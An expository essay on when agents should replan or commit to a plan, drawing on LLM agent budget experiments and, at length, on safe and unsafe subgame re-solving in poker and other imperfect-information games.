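Replanning at every step can make an agent much slower to reach its goal. Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally good exits, each 10 steps away, and its planning is so noisy that it picks a direction at random each time it plans. If it plans once and keeps to the plan, it gets out in 10 steps, but if it replans at every step, it takes 100 on average. Keeping to the plan helps here even though the agent's preferences never change.

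*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares agents that score only the next step with agents that look ahead. On two sets of questions about a database of linked facts, accuracy fell as the questions required more steps, but it fell more slowly for the agents that looked ahead. Keeping several candidate paths open didn't solve the problem, because the agent still ranked them by short-sighted scores. The difference comes from errors in the scores, and is weak evidence about how often an agent should plan. An agent that chooses one step at a time can do well if its scores account for later steps.

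### One plan for a shared budget

One case looks at first like a comparison between a resolute agent and an impulsive one. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (September 2026), Shen, Fan and colleagues gave two versions of the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model a budget of 29 units to spend on eight items over seven periods. Both versions looked up every item's value and used a tool to run code. The base model looked for the best combination in each period separately, spent 27 units in the first three periods, and scored 0. The version with further training computed a single plan for all seven periods, carried it out, and scored 1, the maximum.

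The score measures total value at the end of the run, on a scale where 0 means no better than a simple default rule. This objective doesn't change during the run, so the trained model had no reason to abandon its plan and needed no resolve to carry it out. The base model wrongly treated money left over for later as worthless. An agent that chose afresh in each period but valued unspent money correctly could have done just as well as the trained model.

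The case is also a single pair of runs, which Shen and colleagues present as an illustration, not an estimate of how often such failures happen. Their averages are better evidence. On 100 budget problems of this type, training raised the mean score from 0.117 to 0.843. The base model scored 0.984 when it was given the same problems in writing and only had to answer. It scored 0.132 when it had to act step by step but knew all the item values from the start. It could therefore solve the written problems, and missing information explains little of its failure when acting step by step.

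The averages still don't isolate the effect of making one plan, because training also changed how the model gathered information. In another pair of runs, the base model began spending after looking up four of the eight items, while the trained model looked up all of them. In a third pair, where every inspection had a price, the base model paid 134 to inspect all 14 options, while the trained model paid 27 to inspect eight.

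### Replanning as part of the trained policy

Shen and colleagues' model learned from final outcomes alone. Training didn't directly reward it for planning over the whole period, but runs in which it did so presumably scored higher, which made such planning more likely. This blurs the distinction between the two designs, because the model reasons afresh during each run but in a way that whole-policy optimization has selected.

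The gym customer shows what this can do. Suppose the customer has a planner that always restarts the clock, so that whenever it runs after the purchase, the customer goes home. Training can't change the planner, but it can change when the planner runs. As before, one customer in ten hurts a knee after buying, which makes exercising worth −10 by the front-desk weights. For a customer who buys a membership, the expected scores from the start are

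- −1 if the planner always runs,
- −0.2 if it never runs, and
- +0.8 if it runs only when the knee is hurt.

Training on the front-desk score favours the third rule, which produces the same behaviour as the best policy from the start. The planner is still short-sighted, but the agent as a whole is resolute. If training instead credited each step with a return measured from that step, running the planner would score 0 and not running it would score −1, even with a sound knee. The agent would learn to run the planner every time, and then to stop buying memberships.

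Paglieri and colleagues trained a language model to decide at every step whether to write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one. Its training score was the discounted total of task rewards minus a penalty for the tokens used to write plans. A new plan was therefore worth writing only if it improved later rewards by more than the penalty. Because they used exponential discounting, the training involved no conflict between earlier and later preferences.

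Llama-3.1-8B did not learn this skill from outcomes alone. After reinforcement learning with no earlier preparation, the version that could plan did worse than the one that only acted. The model was then first trained to imitate 1,024 runs by a larger model, which had planned at varied intervals. Reinforcement learning after this step produced a planning agent that beat its counterpart without plans. It also scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model, 0.387 against 0.379, while using 85% fewer tokens.

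During reinforcement learning, the agent got better at telling when to finish a plan and when to drop it. According to a language model that judged the runs, the share of plans it completed rose from 16% to 20%, and the share it dropped for good reason rose from 35% to 41%.

Penalizing tokens more heavily made the agent write fewer plans, with little loss in performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that some of the planning had moved into the model's weights. If so, the number of written plans is a poor guide to how an agent chooses, and an agent that rarely writes a new plan may still be changing course.

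## Re-solving a trained strategy in games with hidden information

Poker programs give the best measurements of what happens when an agent replans on top of a trained policy. In games small enough to analyse completely, researchers can calculate exactly how much a policy would lose to the strategy that best exploits it. A poker player's preferences don't change during a hand, and a program keeps a record of everything it has seen and done. A new choice made during the hand can still conflict with the original plan, because some of the cards are hidden and the plan has to work against any opponent.

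Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve. Developers therefore solve a smaller version in advance, which treats similar hands alike and allows only a few bet sizes. This gives them a rough strategy (the game theorist's word for a policy) for the whole game, called the *blueprint*. During play, the program *re-solves* the part of the game it has reached, called the *subgame*, by computing a finer strategy and using it there instead of the blueprint.

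A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses to its best opponent than an optimal strategy would. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the optimal strategies are those with the best worst case. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that these strategies also make up the Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither player gains by deviating alone.

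### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a game called Coin Toss to explain the difficulty. A fair coin is tossed, and only its holder sees the result. The holder can either sell the coin or play. Selling gives the holder +0.50 if the coin landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails. If the holder plays, a second player guesses how the coin landed. The holder loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The guesser may also forfeit, which gives the holder 1 and is never sensible.

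Let h be the probability that the guesser says heads. Playing is then worth 1 − 2h to a holder with heads and 2h − 1 to a holder with tails. In each case, a good holder chooses whichever is worth more, playing or selling.

- If the guesser always says heads, the holder sells heads for 0.50 and plays tails for 1, an average of 0.75.
- If the guesser always says tails, the holder plays heads for 1 and sells tails for −0.50, an average of 0.25.
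- If the guesser says heads 25% of the time, playing and selling are worth the same in both cases, and the holder averages 0.

In general, the holder averages the distance between h and 1/4. The holder can always get 0 by selling every time, so 25% heads is optimal, and the distance from 25% is the guesser's exploitability. (A later passage in the paper gives the better mix as 75% heads, which has the two sides the wrong way round.)

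The value of selling affects the guesser's best mix even though the holder has already declined to sell when the guesser acts. Suppose selling were worth −0.50 after heads and +0.50 after tails. The guesser would face the same two guesses with the same payoffs, but the best mix would now be to guess heads 75% of the time. A guesser who looks only at what can still happen therefore can't tell which mix is right. McClennen's separability fails in this game even for a player whose preferences never change.

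### Trusting the blueprint about the past

Brown and Sandholm use a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss. The holder plays 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. The guesser guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. The holder's best response to this guesser is to sell heads for 0.50 and play tails, which is also worth 0.50, so the guesser's exploitability is 0.50.

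Now suppose the guesser re-solves when the holder plays. The most obvious method assumes that the holder has followed the blueprint so far. The chance that the coin shows heads is then

(1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 0.6.

Saying heads is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 to the guesser, and saying tails is worth −0.2. The guesser therefore always says heads, and exploitability rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Game theorists call this method *unsafe* re-solving.

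The calculation is correct if the holder follows the blueprint, since always saying heads then earns the guesser about 0.19 per game, while the optimal mix earns 0. But a holder who knows how the guesser replans will sell heads and play tails. The holder has already decided by the time the guesser chooses, but that decision depended on what the holder expected the guesser to do. The same problem arises with the lender who reads the borrower's policy. Optimizing from the start takes this response into account because it looks for the mix with the best worst-case result across all holders, whereas the replanner looks for the best reply to the blueprint's holder alone.

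Re-solving can produce an exploitable strategy even when the guesser's belief is correct. Suppose the blueprint is an equilibrium in which the holder plays equally often with heads and with tails. The guesser then believes that heads is 50% likely, so both guesses, and every mixture of them, are worth 0. Only guessing heads 25% of the time is unexploitable, but comparing expected values again gives no reason to choose it. The absent-minded driver's planner had the same problem when its options tied.

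Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, make this point with rock-paper-scissors. If the first player chooses each move with equal probability, always playing rock is an optimal reply for the second player, with an average score of 0. But it loses every game if the first player switches to paper.

### Letting the opponent opt out

Burch and colleagues remedy this by re-solving a slightly different game, in which the opponent can reconsider the choices that led to the current position.

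1. For every hand the opponent might hold on reaching the subgame, record what the opponent could earn there by playing as well as possible against the blueprint.
2. Deal the hidden cards with the probabilities that chance and the program's own earlier play give them. Leave out any assumption about how the opponent has played.
3. Let the opponent look at its hand and choose between opting out, for the recorded value, and entering the subgame.
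4. Solve this game for both sides. Use the program's half of the solution and throw the opponent's half away.

The opponent can guarantee itself the recorded values by always opting out, and the program can hold it to those values by playing the blueprint. So in the solution, entering can't be worth more than the recorded value for any hand; otherwise the opponent would enter with that hand and come out ahead. An opponent who plans for the whole game therefore gains nothing new by steering toward this subgame. This makes the re-solving *safe*, meaning that it can't raise the program's exploitability.

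In Coin Toss, the recorded values are 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. If the guesser always said heads, a holder with heads would opt out for 0 and a holder with tails would enter for 1, which is more than the recorded 0.50. The solver therefore rejects that plan. Among the plans that never forfeit, it accepts any in which the guesser says heads between 50% and 75% of the time. These plans have an exploitability between 0.25 and 0.50.

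The optimal 25% is not among them, because it would let a holder with heads earn 0.50 by playing, which exceeds the recorded 0. A poor blueprint can thus rule out the best strategy by imposing a limit that an optimal player would have no reason to keep. The blueprint is also an acceptable solution, so the program might keep forfeiting a quarter of the time.

### Better promises

The recorded values work much like the augmented state that keeps a risk-averse replanner to its plan. They summarize what the original strategy requires of the program at this point in the game. According to *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), safe re-solving needs only these values and the probabilities that the program would have played to this point with each of its possible hands, so the rest of the earlier solution can be discarded. Saving memory was one of Burch and colleagues' aims,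 since a machine with little memory can discard a strategy and reconstruct a suitable one when needed.

However, the risk-averse agent's threshold leads it to the plan that was best at the start, whereas the recorded values only prevent the program from doing worse than the blueprint. The program is resolute about that limit on its losses but not about its actions, which may be quite different from the blueprint's.

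The recorded values affect which strategies the program can find. Brown and Sandholm observe that an opponent who reaches a subgame by passing up something better has given the program a gift. A holder who plays heads gives up a sale worth 0.50, so the program can safely raise the opt-out value for heads from 0 to 0.50. The solver then allows any probability of heads from 25% to 75%, including the optimum. If the same gift could apply in several subgames, the program has to divide it among them, or the combined concessions could make the opponent's mistake profitable.

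One can also replace the recorded values with estimates of what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In Coin Toss these are +0.50 and −0.50, and the only acceptable plan is then to choose heads 25% of the time. This gives up the guarantee, since the estimates may be wrong, but values can be easier to estimate than strategies. Brown and Sandholm solved a model only 0.02% the size of the poker game it represented. An expert opponent could beat the resulting strategies by 112 units a hand in one seat and 21 in the other. Yet the second player's expected winnings under perfect play were 35 units in the model, close to the true 37.

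A stored summary also keeps separate searches consistent with each other. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which one player secretly picks heads or tails, a public chance event sends the second player to one of two rooms, and the second player then picks heads or tails, trying not to match the first. The second player is safe as long as their probability of picking heads averages one half across the two rooms. Picking heads in the first room and tails in the second is therefore optimal, and so is tossing a coin in both. But a program that follows the first plan in the first room and tosses a coin in the second picks heads 75% of the time, and an opponent who always picks heads will exploit it.

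Šustr and colleagues found this fault in an existing program, Online Outcome Sampling, which ran a separate search in each situation that came up. After a million iterations, each of its solutions had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy it actually played had an exploitability of 0.17. In chess, where nothing is hidden, a program can safely mix moves from different solutions if each solution is optimal from every position. Safe re-solving avoids the fault because, as Šustr and colleagues put it, the program in effect follows a single equilibrium throughout, although nobody has written that equilibrium down.

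### Saving the solution for the next game

In some games, safe re-solving takes too much computation. In dark chess, players see only part of the board, and there are too many positions to list once each player considers what the other might know. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) therefore re-solve only for the positions still possible given the player's own information, and hold the rest of the player's strategy fixed.

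This shortcut loses the guarantee, as one of their examples shows. The player sees a random number from 1 to 100 that the opponent does not see, and both then choose heads or tails. The opponent wins if the choices match. Under the blueprint, the player chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which is slightly too often. If the number is 17 and the strategy for the other 99 numbers is fixed, the best correction is to choose tails every time on 17, which lowers the overall share of heads to 51.48%. But the player would reason the same way about every number, and would therefore always choose tails and lose every game to an opponent who does the same.

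Zhang and Sandholm prove that the player can avoid this by playing each game from the existing blueprint and writing that game's solution into the blueprint only for later games. Suppose the player writes the correction for 17 into the blueprint, and the next two games bring new numbers and similar corrections. The overall share of heads is then 50.44%. When a fourth number comes up, only a small correction is still needed, so the solver sets heads to 8% for that number. This brings the overall share to exactly 50%, and later solutions don't change it.

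A solution is unsafe in the game that prompted it but safe in every game afterwards. In the current game, the opponent's play and chance determine which situation the player re-solves, so the player is in effect making all the possible corrections at once, each as if it were the only one. For later games, the run-time planner becomes part of training and adds its solutions to the blueprint one at a time, so each takes the earlier ones into account.

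Zhang and Sandholm also tested the shortcut without the safeguard, re-solving in every situation and using the solution immediately. Exploitability fell in nine of ten small games. In the tenth, an artificial guessing game with 100 numbers, it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0098. Overcorrection is therefore possible, but it did no net harm in the other nine games.

### The poker results of 2017

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in shortened versions of Texas hold'em, using thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand as the unit. In the results below, the blueprints sort about 1.29 million situations for each sequence of bets into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, so the blueprints get better from left to right.

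| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Safe, with the largest minimum improvement | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Estimated values, with gifts and allowance for error | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

The fourth method maximizes the smallest improvement over the recorded values. In Coin Toss, it produces a strategy of 62.5% heads, which has an exploitability of 0.375.

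Unsafe re-solving greatly reduced exploitability with the two weaker blueprints, but with the best one it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable. In a version of the same game with fewer bet sizes, however, unsafe re-solving with the finest blueprint had the lowest exploitability of any method, 0.55 compared with 9.13 for the blueprint alone. Across nine combinations of game and blueprint, it cut exploitability by more than three quarters in eight and failed badly in one. A developer who can't calculate exploitability, as in full-size poker, has no easy way of knowing whether unsafe re-solving helps or hurts.

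Re-solving also helps when an opponent does something the blueprint doesn't cover. Earlier programs treated an unfamiliar bet as the most similar one in the blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's test, a program that did this had an exploitability of 1,465, compared with 119 to 150 for programs that re-solved after the unfamiliar bet. Their program Libratus re-solved in this way in January 2017, when it beat four leading professionals by 147 units a hand over 120,000 hands.

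### Weak blueprints and strong ones

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, compared re-solving methods across many blueprints of varying quality in three small games: Leduc hold'em (poker with six cards), liar's dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Unsafe re-solving did well with poor blueprints, and less well as the blueprints improved. This makes sense because a poor blueprint has many plain mistakes to correct, such as forfeiting in Coin Toss. Once those are gone, mainly the exact mixtures are left to get right, and unsafe re-solving isn't constrained to preserve them.

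They also explain that safe re-solving often gains less than it could because the game with the opt-out can have infinitely many solutions that are equally good in that game but not in the full one. Once the opponent prefers to opt out with every hand, the solver gains nothing in that game by playing better against an opponent who enters. In Coin Toss, a plan that forfeits a quarter of the time scores the same in the game with the opt-out as one that says heads and tails equally often, although the second plan halves exploitability.

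To choose among these solutions, Kubíček and colleagues assume that the opponent occasionally enters by mistake, most often with the hands that the blueprint would have brought there. In Coin Toss, the guesser then guesses heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. It favors heads because of the 60% belief, but only as far as the opt-out values allow. This strategy has the same exploitability as the blueprint, 0.50, but it never forfeits and does better against a holder who follows the blueprint.

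In some of their experiments, this choice cut exploitability to less than half that of ordinary safe re-solving. It performed about as well as the unsafe method and kept the guarantee. They also prove that in some games no solution with an opt-out is part of the best continuation. Coin Toss is an example, because its opt-out values exclude 25% heads.

### A penalty for moving away from the blueprint

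All these methods solve the subgame using tables of its possible states, which is impossible in very large games. In a second 2026 paper, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm instead continue to train a neural network during play, starting from the position the program has reached. One version includes the opt-out and uses a small temporary network to learn when the opponent would take it. Another assumes that past play followed the blueprint, as unsafe re-solving does, but adds a penalty for moving away from the blueprint, which stays fixed.

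For a single decision, the penalized program maximizes

expected value − η · (divergence from the fixed strategy),

where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and η sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a simple form: each action's probability is proportional to its probability under the fixed strategy, multiplied by e^(value/η).

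When a replanner is indifferent between actions, the penalty keeps it at its blueprint. Suppose the guesser's blueprint is the optimal 25% heads, and it believes there is a 50% chance that the coin shows heads. Both guesses are worth 0, so only the penalty affects the choice, and the guesser stays at 25%. If the belief is slightly off, at 51%, an unpenalized replanner would always say heads and have an exploitability of 0.75. With η at 0.2, the value in Kubicek and colleagues' experiments, the guesser moves only to about 29% heads, and its exploitability is 0.04.

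The penalty helps much less when the blueprint is poor. With Brown and Sandholm's blueprint and its belief of 60%, the same penalty leads to playing heads about 94% of the time. Exploitability rises from 0.50 to 0.69, only slightly better than the 0.75 without a penalty.

Kubicek and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If the fixed strategies of the two players have a combined exploitability of ε, and the program solves the whole game with the penalty, the exploitability of the result is at most

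ε + (the largest payoff) · √(4ε/η).

A player can gain little by leaving a nearly optimal strategy, so even a modest penalty outweighs the gain. The theorem's limit on exploitability is loose, at about 0.65 when ε is 0.02, η is 0.2 and the largest payoff is 1. If the program solves only a subgame, the limit applies only there, and exploitability in the full game can exceed it. But in experiments on two one-move games with nearly optimal blueprints, a fixed penalty kept the strategy close to equilibrium. When the reference strategy gradually followed the program's current one, as it does in ordinary training, play drifted toward an exploitable best reply.

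The large-scale tests used Goofspiel and Battleship. At every decision, the replanning program trained for an extra 10 or 30 seconds from the current position. Its opponent used the same extra time to continue training its blueprint from the start of the game. Replanning won over 80% of Battleship games, which is good evidence that training from the current position was more useful than the same amount of general training. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a program can regularly beat one opponent and still be exploitable by another, like the guesser who beats the blueprint's holder by always saying heads.

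Kubicek and colleagues reset the network to the blueprint after every game. Early tests had shown that updates for one subgame also changed the policy in others, because the same connection weights determine the policy everywhere, and this made play worse overall. Zhang and Sandholm's proof allows a program to keep its solutions, but it assumes that each solution changes the policy only in the situations it was meant for, which is true of a table but not of a shared network.

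### Approximate solutions and additional players

Safe re-solving is less safe when the solution is inaccurate. Burch and colleagues show that errors in the subgame solution add to exploitability, and that errors in the original strategy can add to it many times over when players could hold many different hands. In Kubicek and colleagues' small games, every method improved weak blueprints. But with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the version with the opt-out made the program slightly more exploitable, even when it had more time. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that the solver hadn't fully converged in earlier subgames and that its estimates of the opt-out values were noisy. A nearly optimal blueprint leaves little room for improvement, so small errors can outweigh the gain.

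The guarantees also require a game between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss. Schmid and colleagues note that even an exact equilibrium guarantees less in other games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example with three players in which the first player's new strategy moves one unit of payoff from the second player to the third without changing the first player's payoff. The second player could avoid the loss by responding, so the most they could earn hasn't changed, and checking that value doesn't reveal the problem. But the second player now has a new reason to deviate.

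Li and Huang count a new strategy as harmful if it adds more than 0.02 antes to the most that any one player could gain by deviating. With three players, the standard method with an opt-out produced harmful strategies in 29% of cases in Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game, and in 2% of cases in Leduc hold'em. Pluribus, which plays six-player hold'em at a superhuman level, re-solves without any guarantee against such harm.

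After computing a new strategy, their own method calculates an upper limit on the harm it could do and keeps the blueprint if that limit is above 0.02. In the three-player tests, this check rejected every harmful strategy while accepting 41% of the standard method's solutions in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc hold'em. In six-player Kuhn poker, re-solving took 170 minutes and the check took about 27 seconds. But the check has to follow the subgame to its end, so it doesn't yet cover programs that stop their search early and rely on a learned evaluator for the rest.
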